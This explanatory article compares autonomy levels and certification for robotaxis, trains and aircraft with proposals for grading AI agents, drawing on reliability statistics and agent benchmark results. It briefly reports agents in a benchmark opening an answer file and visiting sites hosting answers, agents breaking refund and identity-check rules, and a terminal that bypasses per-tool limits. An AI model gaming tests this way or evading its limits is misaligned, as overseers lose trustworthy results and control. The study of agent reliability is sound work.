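# How AI agents differ from autonomous vehicles and robots, and what this means for certifying them by level

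## What do autonomy levels for vehicles and robots certify?

An autonomy level is a grade for how a machine and a person divide a task. Such levels exist for cars, trains, ships, aircraft and surgical robots. Regulators often consider the level when they decide what a manufacturer has to prove before a machine goes into service, but the level alone doesn't certify the machine. It describes the design, and approval rests on other evidence. Several authors now want to grade AI agents in the same way. An AI agent is a software system in which a general-purpose model plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal that a user sets. Grading agents might lead to level-based certification, in which an outside body certifies that an agent may operate at a stated autonomy level.

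### The driving scale and a robotaxi

The best-known scale, J3016, covers driving. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicle makers, published the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, in 2021. One example of driving automation is a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers inside a fixed part of one city.

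The robotaxi's software performs the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to set off, which SAE counts as strategic functions. The passenger chooses the destination, such as the airport.

Engineers design the software to perform this task only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain, or ODD. The robotaxi's ODD might specify a list of streets, a top speed and no heavy snow. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A vehicle operates as designed only while every condition in its ODD holds.

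When something breaks or snow arrives, SAE calls the response "fallback", and its levels depend largely on who has to perform it. A Level 4 robotaxi must do so itself by reaching a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. It might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and summon help. At Level 3, a person performs the fallback, so the system issues a request to intervene, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and relies on the person being ready to take over.

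People may still help a Level 4 car. Suppose it stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car is still Level 4, because the assistant gave advice and the software did all the driving.

With these terms the six levels follow from a few questions about who does what:

- At Level 0 a human driver performs the whole driving task, perhaps with warnings or a moment of emergency braking from the car.
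- At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed on a sustained basis, and the driver does the rest.
- At Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- At Level 3 it performs the entire driving task within its ODD, and a person stands ready for the fallback.
- At Level 4 it performs the fallback as well, still within its ODD.
- At Level 5 it does all this wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

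The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system and its user to do, not on how well the car drives. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify the level. Under the scale, a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still responsible for the fallback. A Level 5 car that meets a road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to Level 4.

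The levels do not rank how advanced the technology is. Airport shuttles that run on fixed, enclosed courses have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. The difference lies in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a feature is designed to work. "Level 4" by itself could describe a robotaxi or a parking aid, so SAE requires both the level and the ODD for an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4.

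### Other machines

Other industries have their own scales. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) grades urban trains in its standard IEC 62290-1. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) defined four degrees of ship autonomy for a review of its rules, which it finished in 2021, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out three levels for AI in aviation in a 2024 concept paper. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for unmanned systems in general. The usual scale for surgical robots, which Yang and colleagues proposed in *Science Robotics* in 2017, has no official standing.

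| Machine | Scale | Function | Lowest and highest grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urban trains | IEC | Running a train | 0, a driver runs on sight; 4, no staff on board |
| Ships | IMO | Operating a ship | 1, crew aboard with automated aids; 4, the ship's own system decides and acts |
| Aviation systems | EASA | A stated aviation task | 1, assistance to a human; 3, advanced automation |
| Unmanned systems | NIST | A mission | 0, remote control; 10, no human help on the hardest missions |
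| Surgical robots | Yang and colleagues | A surgical procedure | 0, the surgeon does everything; 5, no surgeon needed |

Unlike the other scales, NIST's counts the difficulty of the mission and the surroundings as well as the human's share of the work. But in every row, the grade applies to a named function of one kind of machine, and it means little without the conditions of use. For example, a metro train with no staff on board usually runs on track that the operator has closed to everyone else, so nobody would take its grade to cover trains on a line with level crossings, let alone buses.

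### The level and the certificate

Approval to operate depends on further evidence about a particular design, so the same regulator can reach different decisions about two robotaxis at the same level in the same city. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, demonstrate that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance on the road. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. In a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case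 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The ODD also needs evidence. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should show that the vehicle is safe inside its stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The division of work still helps determine which procedure applies, and the UN framework excludes assisted-driving systems, according to CTV News.

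### What an AI agent is made of

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. For certification, defining an agent by its parts is more useful, because each part may come from a different supplier and any of them may change.

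The model is the general-purpose component that determines what to do next. The scaffold is the software around it, which supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a search or a payment. Permissions are what the system is authorised and technically allowed to do in a given deployment. The environment is everything the agent can reach or receive input from, including people.

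Suppose an airline puts an agent on its customer-service page. A passenger writes that she needs to fly on Thursday instead of Tuesday. The scaffold passes her message to the model, along with the airline's instructions and a list of three tools, one each for reading a booking, changing it and issuing a refund. The model outputs a call to the first tool. The scaffold runs the call and returns the booking, and the model then either calls the tool that changes the flight or writes a question to the passenger. This loop continues until the agent has handled the request. The agent's environment consists of the booking system, the payment system and the passenger, together with anything she writes or attaches.

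The same model could probably also write a computer program or translate a contract. Those are capabilities, things the system is technically able to do. The airline hasn't given it permission to do either, or any tools for them beyond writing text back to the passenger.

### The driving scale applied to agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, closely adapt the SAE scale. Their six levels, A.0 to A.5, replace the driver with a "principal", the person or people who direct the system. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task under direct oversight, and at A.2 it automates a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it performs all tasks independently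 in certain circumstances. At A.5 it needs no oversight, which they consider undesirable unless other strong limits are in place.

On this scale, the airline agent is at about A.3 if a staff member has to approve each refund. If the airline removes that step and has the agent call a human only when a request falls outside the rules, the agent moves to A.4. This changes one setting in the scaffold and leaves the model the same.

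The agent scale lacks two features of the SAE scale for cars. SAE grades one defined task, whereas the agent scale refers to "tasks" without listing them. SAE also requires a Level 4 car to bring itself to a safe stop when its operating conditions are no longer met, while at A.4 the human principal keeps oversight for those moments. Level 4 therefore means different things in the two schemes. The difference is large for a certifier, because at A.4 somebody has to show that the human will be there and will notice the problem.

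Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think autonomy is not enough by itself, so they also grade efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality. A Waymo robotaxi gets A.4 for autonomy but only G.2 for generality, the grade for mastery of closely related tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets A.3 and G.3 when it has tools. A certificate that recorded only autonomy would show that the car is more autonomous but not that it is less general. They also point out that a single model's grades can vary greatly with the tools and environment a developer gives it.

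In a second adaptation, *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) model liability for harm caused by AI agents on British law for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, if a car speeds while driving itself, an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible instead of the person in the driving seat. The paper proposes five levels for agents, with liability shifting from the user towards the developer as the user loses control. An agent's level depends on how general its functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can access external tools and systems.

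The boundary between the levels is not sharp. In the paper's summary, the shift towards developers begins at Level 3, but in the body, users at Level 3 still count as "in charge". The split into users and developers also fits the airline case badly. With a car, the law can start with whoever sits in the driving seat. In the airline case, the passenger who types the request is a user in the ordinary sense, but the airline chose the tools and set the refund rules, and another company trained the model.

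Soder and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Cars operate in a "somewhat bounded domain", they write, and how to measure an agent's level remains an open research question. Their most important caveat is that agents have no approval regime comparable to the one for self-driving cars. The British Act requires the authorities to approve a self-driving car before it goes on the road, and the shift in liability is additional to that approval. Agents have so far been given levels without such a requirement, although Feng, McDonald and Zhang have proposed "autonomy certificates" to address this.

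Whether such an approval could work for agents depends on six things that a robotaxi's certificate takes for granted:

1. A robotaxi has bounded conditions of use, such as streets and weather, while the airline agent has to deal with whatever a passenger types.
2. Engineers built the robotaxi's software for a single function, while the agent's model can do a great many things that the airline never asked of it.
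3. A failing car can often slow down and stop while there is still time to intervene, but a refund may go through before anyone has looked at it.
4. Car makers can treat many failures as independent, such as a worn brake or a dirty sensor, while thousands of copies of one agent may make the same mistake on the same day.
5. A certificate describes a stable version of a design, and the company that supplies the agent's model may replace it within months.
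6. Rain and roadworks do not adapt to defeat a car, whereas a person who wants an undeserved refund can keep rewording the request until one version works.

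## What evidence does a certificate rest on?

Before a dangerous machine goes into service, its developer has to make a case for how it will behave over years of use, based on its design and its behaviour in tests. The six assumptions about the robotaxi allow its developer to make that case.

### From hazards to a tolerable failure rate

The work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone, trace each to possible causes, and judge how bad the outcome would be. For example, a robotaxi might fail to brake for a pedestrian because of a dirty camera, a software error or worn brake pads. The developer has to make severe outcomes rarer than mild ones.

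The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a target of about one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for each type of catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft. The target comes from old accident records, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours from all system faults together. They then divided this allowance among an assumed hundred types of catastrophic failure.

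Many other industries use IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems that expresses its targets as safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL differs from an autonomy level because it grades how dependably a safety function has to work. The standard sets separate numerical targets for functions that run continuously and functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Level | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Rare demands: chance of failing when needed |
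| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Car makers follow a related standard, ISO 26262, which also considers how easily the driver could avoid the harm. Here the autonomy level changes the evidence, because a robotaxi has no driver.

To show that a design meets its target, engineers can use the known failure rates of its parts to calculate how often the hardware will fail. Design errors don't follow such rates, so developers try to prevent them with written requirements, independent review and tests for every requirement. They also test the finished system. After approval they monitor it in service, since the earlier evidence may turn out to be wrong.

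### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how much testing can contribute. Suppose a system fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

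p ≈ 3/n

Under the "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a test of that length would produce a failure at least 95 per cent of the time.

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a nuclear reactor whose protection software was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands to shut the reactor down. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. The target could be this modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system with no software. Even so, the regulator's licensing decision relied on qualitative arguments, and the utility company offered the test as an extra.

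Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the failure rates aviation requires. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

Road deaths are more common, but still so rare that testing for them takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

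Suppose a certifier wants to know that the airline agent takes a destructive action, such as cancelling the wrong passenger's booking, in at most one task per million. By the same rule, the agent has to complete 3 million tasks without a destructive action.

Littlewood and Wright show that fixing the fault after a failure and rerunning the same test can be too lenient. An early failure is evidence that the software is poor, and a developer who can retry without limit will eventually pass, however bad the system is. Under their alternative, if the reactor software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle 5,635 more demands without failing, about a thousand more than the original test required. They also warn against treating the bound as the actual failure rate, because the remaining 1 per cent of doubt allows for a rate of any size.

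### Why testing alone is not enough

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing cannot establish an ultra-low failure rate for software. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail once in 10 billion hours on average, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

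Butler and Finelli also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to use a statistical model to project how much more reliable a program might become as programmers find and remove bugs during testing. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a longer version of the paper, they extend that trend to the reliability an aircraft would need. They estimate that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up, because rarer bugs take longer to appear in testing.

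The other shortcut is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the computer uses the output that the majority agree on. If each version fails independently with a probability p of one in a million per run, the probability that two fail on the same run is about 3p², or three in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is about one in 100 million.

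However, two teams may misread the same instruction or fail on the same difficult case. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions' failures are not independent, the hourly chance of failure could be anything from zero to about one in 100. To demonstrate independence, a tester would have to measure how often two versions fail together. That rate is also ultra-low, so measuring it raises the original problem again. Whether failures are independent is also a question for agents when thousands of copies share one model.

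Aviation certifies software without claiming that it meets any particular failure rate. Its software standard, DO-178C, sets how much checking a program needs according to how bad its failure would be. For the most critical programs, developers have to trace the code to written requirements, show through testing that every condition in every decision can affect that decision's outcome, and have someone other than the author check much of the work. Engineers accept the software because people can inspect its requirements and code, and because the aircraft usually has some backup.

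Much of this evidence is missing for an agent. Its scaffold is ordinary code, which an engineer can check in the usual way. But the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that implement a rule such as "never refund more than the passenger paid". A certificate for an agent therefore has to rest more on testing than a certificate for an aircraft does.

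### What makes agents easier to test

One large advantage of agents is that testers can run many copies at once at low cost. Suppose each task takes two minutes on a simulated booking system and costs ten cents. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, 3 million tasks would take about 100 hours and cost $300,000. This is far cheaper than driving 275 million miles, and no one gets hurt when the agent makes a mistake.

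Butler and Finelli allow for cases of this kind. The time needed depends on how many inputs a system handles in real use and how quickly a tester can run each one. For a flight controller that handles ten inputs per second, testing in real time takes 1.14 million years. For a system that handles one input per day, with tests that take a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes about 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because software that controls machinery in real time rarely handles so few inputs. An agent that deals with a few hundred passengers a day is much closer to the system with one input per day than to the flight controller, and its target would probably be less strict than an aircraft's.

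Still, 3 million clean tasks are good evidence only if they match the operational profile, meaning the mix of situations the agent will meet in real use and how often each occurs. In the reactor case, the parties agreed that the utility's simulator could produce realistic demands in the right proportions. A tester who generates 3 million ordinary flight changes learns little about how the agent treats a passenger whose booking is in someone else's name. Running 300 tasks 10,000 times each doesn't help much either, because those 3 million runs cover only 300 situations.

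The bound also assumes that every failure is noticed. If the checker catches only a fraction d of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(nd), so a checker that misses half of all destructive actions doubles the number of tasks required. For the reactor, the parties agreed that they could judge every result correctly. But 3 million agent transcripts are too many for people to read, so the checker will probably be another model, which will make errors of its own.

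A developer who can repeat the whole test in a week can keep adjusting the agent until it passes, a practice that worried Littlewood and Wright. A certifier would therefore need to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

### Six premises

Each of the six premises behind a robotaxi's certificate supports a different part of the argument from tests to use.

| Premise | What it contributes |
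| --- | --- |
| Conditions of use are bounded | Testers can sample the situations that the system will meet |
| The system performs only its function | Engineers can decide in advance what counts as a failure |
| There is time to intervene or recover | Many failures do no harm, so a higher failure rate is tolerable |
| Units fail independently | One fault affects few units at a time, and backups make total failure much rarer |
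| The tested version is the one in use | Clean trials count as evidence about the system that people rely on |
| Hazards do not adapt to the system | The failure rate stays the same after outsiders learn where the system is weak |

No physical machine satisfies all six premises perfectly. Car makers send out software updates, for example, and a design fault can affect every car of one model. But regulators have usually found the premises close enough to the truth to work with.

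Researchers disagree about how well this reasoning transfers to agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) start from the classical definition of reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that three things this definition needs are poorly defined for agents. It is unclear what counts as failure, because an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. The operational profile is open-ended, because an agent may meet web pages and instructions that no one listed in advance. The operating conditions also shift as the surrounding software, data and users change. They propose measuring what they can now while developing the formal theory.

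Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more confident in the established methods, provided that engineers reinterpret some of the terms. Exposure might mean tool calls instead of miles, and a repair might mean retraining the model. But they say reliability evidence applies only to the exact configuration that a company deploys, so the company has to retest the affected parts whenever it changes a prompt, tool or model. For agents, it matters a great deal how often these changes happen and whether a test can finish before the next one.

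Both papers require a definition of failure and stated conditions of use before anyone can claim a failure rate. They differ mainly on how soon anyone will be able to write these down for an agent.

### What tests of agents have found so far

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. The first was a subset of 165 questions from GAIA, which contains general questions that may require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service and includes airline tasks that closely resemble the work of the airline agent described earlier. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the remaining 26.

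Their method calls for running each task five times under identical settings. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, imitating hasty users with typos and abbreviations, and changed the format of the data. In another round, each tool call had a 20 per cent chance of a fault, such as a timeout. Each agent rated its own confidence after a task. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the records for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

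The consistency score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and an even split scores 0. Predictable failures are easier for a certifier to manage, because it can exclude the few tasks that an agent fails every time. It can't do this if the agent may fail any task on any day.

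Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports each agent's scores, averaged over both sets of tasks. The 15 agents' scores span a wide range on some measures and a narrow one on others.

| Measure | What it records | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Tasks completed correctly | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | Same result on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
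| Prompt robustness | Accuracy kept when the wording changes | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | Match between average confidence and success | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence in successes than in failures (chance is 0.5) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Compliance | Tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Most agents handled broken tools well, but some were more sensitive to a change of wording. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved consistently. An agent may correctly estimate that it succeeds on about 80 per cent of tasks and still be unable to tell which ones it will fail. A company that wants the agent to call a human when it is likely to fail needs it to identify those tasks in advance.

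The researchers' main conclusion is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability probably did improve less than accuracy, though the two scales are hard to compare. Their overall reliability score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, partly because weak agents can score well on consistency by failing every time. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 12.9 per cent, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the best agents.

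The airline results are more directly useful for certification. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model, released in April 2026, completed 79.5 per cent of the tasks correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.83. Rewording the requests did not lower its accuracy. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model shows that it did worse on GAIA's more open-ended questions, with 62.8 per cent accuracy and an overall consistency of 0.61.

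GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 6.4 per cent of the airline tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 64 per cent for a model from two years earlier, March 2024. Progress seems to have stalled more recently, since Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 5.1 per cent for a model from December 2025, although the gap between 5.1 and 6.4 per cent is too small to mean much. All three percentages are multiples of 1/78, which suggests that each task was run three times here instead of five.

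Many violations were minor, but not all. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6, so the judge must have rated at least one of them high. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The autonomy level determines how much of this a certifier can tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents, because a human who reviews each action of a less autonomous agent can catch its mistakes. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. The airline's agent would therefore need to be more reliable if it issued refunds itself than if a staff member approved them.

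The study has several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Its two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers used only one scaffold for each, so results might differ with another. The model that judged the violations makes mistakes. The researchers also turned off random variation in the models' outputs where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in practice. They did not test deliberate attacks, and the newest model they tested dates from May 2026.

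When the researchers audited their GAIA set-up, they found that agents could open a file containing the answers, and that many had gone straight to websites hosting copies of them. They blocked these routes before publishing the final results. They also corrected the consistency formula, which had scored every task with a mixed result as zero.

Even a perfect score on the airline tasks would provide far less evidence than a certificate for unsupervised refunds might need. If an agent ran each of the 26 tasks five times with no violations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2.3 per cent on its violation rate. That treats all 130 runs as independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Counting only the 26 different tasks raises the bound to about 11 per cent, or 110,000 violations per million tasks.

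## Can the tasks of a general-purpose agent be bounded?

A robotaxi's certificate covers driving inside a stated domain, so someone must be able to define that domain, and the car must detect when it is about to leave it. Engineers have a lot of practice at both. *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sorts the conditions that define a domain into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays fixed, such as road types, lanes, junctions, signs and the edges of the permitted area. Environmental conditions include rain, wind, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

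Each condition needs an objective limit. If a car can handle only light rain, the manufacturer has to specify this, with light rain defined as less than 2.5 millimetres per hour. Conditions may also depend on each other. For example, a car might have a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in the rain.

A complete operational design domain can be short. The British Standards Institution (BSI) specification *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) describes the domain for a driverless vehicle trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The vehicle could use spaces shared with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. It could run by day or night, in wind of up to 15 metres per second, rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour, and light or moderate snow. Ice, floods and potholes were outside the domain. BSI withdrew the specification in March 2025,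 after ISO had drawn on it for the international standard, but the example is still a good model of what a certifier would want.

While it drives, the vehicle compares its surroundings with the list. Satellite signals and a map give its position, and other instruments measure its speed and the rainfall. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) notes that simple sensor checks can detect when a physical component leaves its safe range. ISO also wants the vehicle to predict when it will leave the listed conditions, early enough to slow down, ask a person to take over or come to a safe stop. The vehicle can often do this because rain tends to build up over minutes and the edge of a mapped area doesn't move.

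### A domain for a browser, a terminal and email

Now suppose an office worker has an agent as a general assistant. It has a web browser, an email account and a terminal, which is a window for typing commands that run programs on a computer. A developer who tried to copy the driving list might get this far:

| Driving domain | Nearest equivalent for the agent | What software could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
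| Permitted area | Websites, folders and accounts it may open | The address, but not what a page will ask of the agent |
| Road type | Type of task | Very little, because the task arrives as free text |
| Top speed | Limits on spending or on actions per minute | The number |
| Weather | State of the websites and files it works on | Whether a page has changed, but not whether the change matters |
| Other road users | People who write to it | The sender's address, but not the sender's purpose |

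The limits on numbers carry over well, but limits on the type of task do not. The worker might type "sort out my trip to Lisbon", which could mean booking a hotel, moving three meetings, filing an expense claim or cancelling the trip. A robotaxi's passenger can also name any destination in the area, but the car performs the same driving task to get there. The request determines the agent's task, so a developer can't list the tasks without anticipating the requests.

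The agent can also combine its tools. It may have permission to read the customer database and to send email, yet emailing the database to a supplier would be a data breach. Three tools used over ten steps allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences, not counting differences in what the agent types at each step. The terminal further weakens limits set on each tool separately. Unless something blocks its network access, a short program run there can fetch a web page or send a message without going through the browser or email tool, bypassing their limits.

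Websites also differ in how they work. "Cancel" closes a window on one site and cancels the order on another, and one shop adds insurance unless the buyer unticks a box. Under ISO's rules for driving, anything inside a zone that the developer names is part of the domain unless the developer excludes it. By that rule, a developer who writes "the web" is claiming that the agent works properly on every web page, including pages not yet published.

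The developer could cut the list to ten approved websites, remove the terminal, and have the agent draft emails that the worker sends herself. Software could enforce all of these limits, and a certifier could test them. But the agent would be much less useful, since the worker wanted one that could handle whatever came up. If the developer leaves out the limits and lets the agent act alone on any request, the agent is more like a Level 5 car, whose domain ISO describes as unlimited, than a Level 4 robotaxi.

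### One application at a time

The engineer Heidy Khlaaf made a similar point about general-purpose models in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), before agents of this kind were common. Khlaaf starts from hazard analysis, whose results depend on where people use the system. For example, a wrong answer about a drug dose does far more damage in a clinic than in a pub quiz.

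A general model has no operating envelope, meaning no stated domain, so an assessor would have to consider every application anyone might find for it. Khlaaf calls this intractable because there are so many applications, each with its own risks. Most audits instead measure general properties of a model, but a company can't tell from the results whether the model is safe for the company's purpose.

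Khlaaf points to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle across all domains. Khlaaf therefore thinks it unproductive to assume that assessors must first learn to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task. They should pick an application, state its domain and assess the risks there. They should repeat this work for each new application, because even a familiar harm may have different causes and consequences in a new setting.

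This seems right for hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the same distinction in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function by considering that function and its surroundings, but for a general-purpose system they would have to consider every function and every setting. Their examples of specific functions include agents that make travel arrangements, so Bloomfield and Rushby would presumably say that engineers can anticipate the airline agent's hazards.

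But they don't think assessment by application is enough. Many applications may share one general-purpose model, which will face more demands than any single application. They conclude that somebody has to assure the model independently as well, perhaps to a higher standard. Aviation offers a precedent for this too, since regulators certify engine types separately from the aircraft that use them. But an engine's certificate still comes with operating limits, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a language model, which can do many things that a given application never needs.

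Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing the domain of an AI system. The right-hand column below shows whether software could use each one to keep the airline agent within bounds.

| Category | Khlaaf's examples | As a check while the agent runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application or domain | Health, law, finance, transport | Software would have to interpret the request |
| Users and agents | End users, data subjects, human reviewers | A login identifies the customer, but not everyone the booking affects |
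| Vector, the route by which a hazard enters or spreads | Training data, the model, an interface | Software can record which interface a message came through |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language | None, because the airline has to serve these passengers |
| Assets | Data, money, computing power | Access controls can limit what the agent reaches |

The categories work well as a checklist for people. In Khlaaf's hazard table, every hazard has a field for each category, and assessors go through the combinations to find harms they have missed. In one entry, a calculation error in a self-driving car sets the speed limit to an invalid number, and the car accelerates out of control. The fields record that the application is transport, that the fault entered through the source code, and that it affects the system's components. This information may prompt a developer to fix the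 code, but it doesn't enable the car to detect the error on the road.

The same goes for the airline. An assessor who considers "language" may realise that the agent could misread a passenger who writes poor English. That is a good reason to test such messages, but it doesn't set a limit at which the agent should stop. The lack of a run-time check isn't a flaw for risk assessment, which is Khlaaf's main concern. But Khlaaf also hopes that a stated domain will show how a system could leave its safety envelope, and for that the developer needs measurable limits.

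### Boundaries that software can check

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, offer a more formal boundary for agents that work in companies. They define an agent's "operational envelope" as a list of five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Here Π is the set of actions the agent may take, Σ the subjects it may deal with, Φ the safety rules that must always hold, and Γ the laws and regulations that apply. Λ is an autonomy level, from L0, where a human approves every action, to L3, where the agent acts alone within the envelope and reports afterwards.

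One example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report or refer a case to a person, but it may not approve loans or make trades. It covers money-laundering rules, identity checks and sanctions. One safety rule forbids it from telling customers that it has reported them. It works at L2, so it acts alone within these bounds and calls a human when its confidence is low.

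A run complies with the envelope only if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subject is in Σ, and the step breaks no rule in Φ or Γ. Checking the action is easy because a program can compare each tool call with a list. Checking the subject is much less certain because the subject has to be inferred from the text. A rule such as "Never tell a customer about a report" is also difficult to enforce, because an agent can hint at a report in many ways.

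There is little evidence for the envelope itself. Tuan and Sanyal tested whether a structured description of an industry's rules helps a language model write better tests for agents, not whether the envelope keeps an agent within bounds. Using four methods, they generated 1,800 test scenarios and compared them with 125 legal requirements from the United States and Vietnam. Their method covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements, against 33.1 per cent for tests built around imaginary types of customer. Its lead over two simpler methods was not statistically significant, and it was no better at catching faults they had planted. Their own design requires 95 per cent coverage. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform they evaluated.

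This result is discouraging for efforts to bound a general agent, because the task was comparatively easy. Legislators had already written down the requirements, and the tests still missed about half of them.

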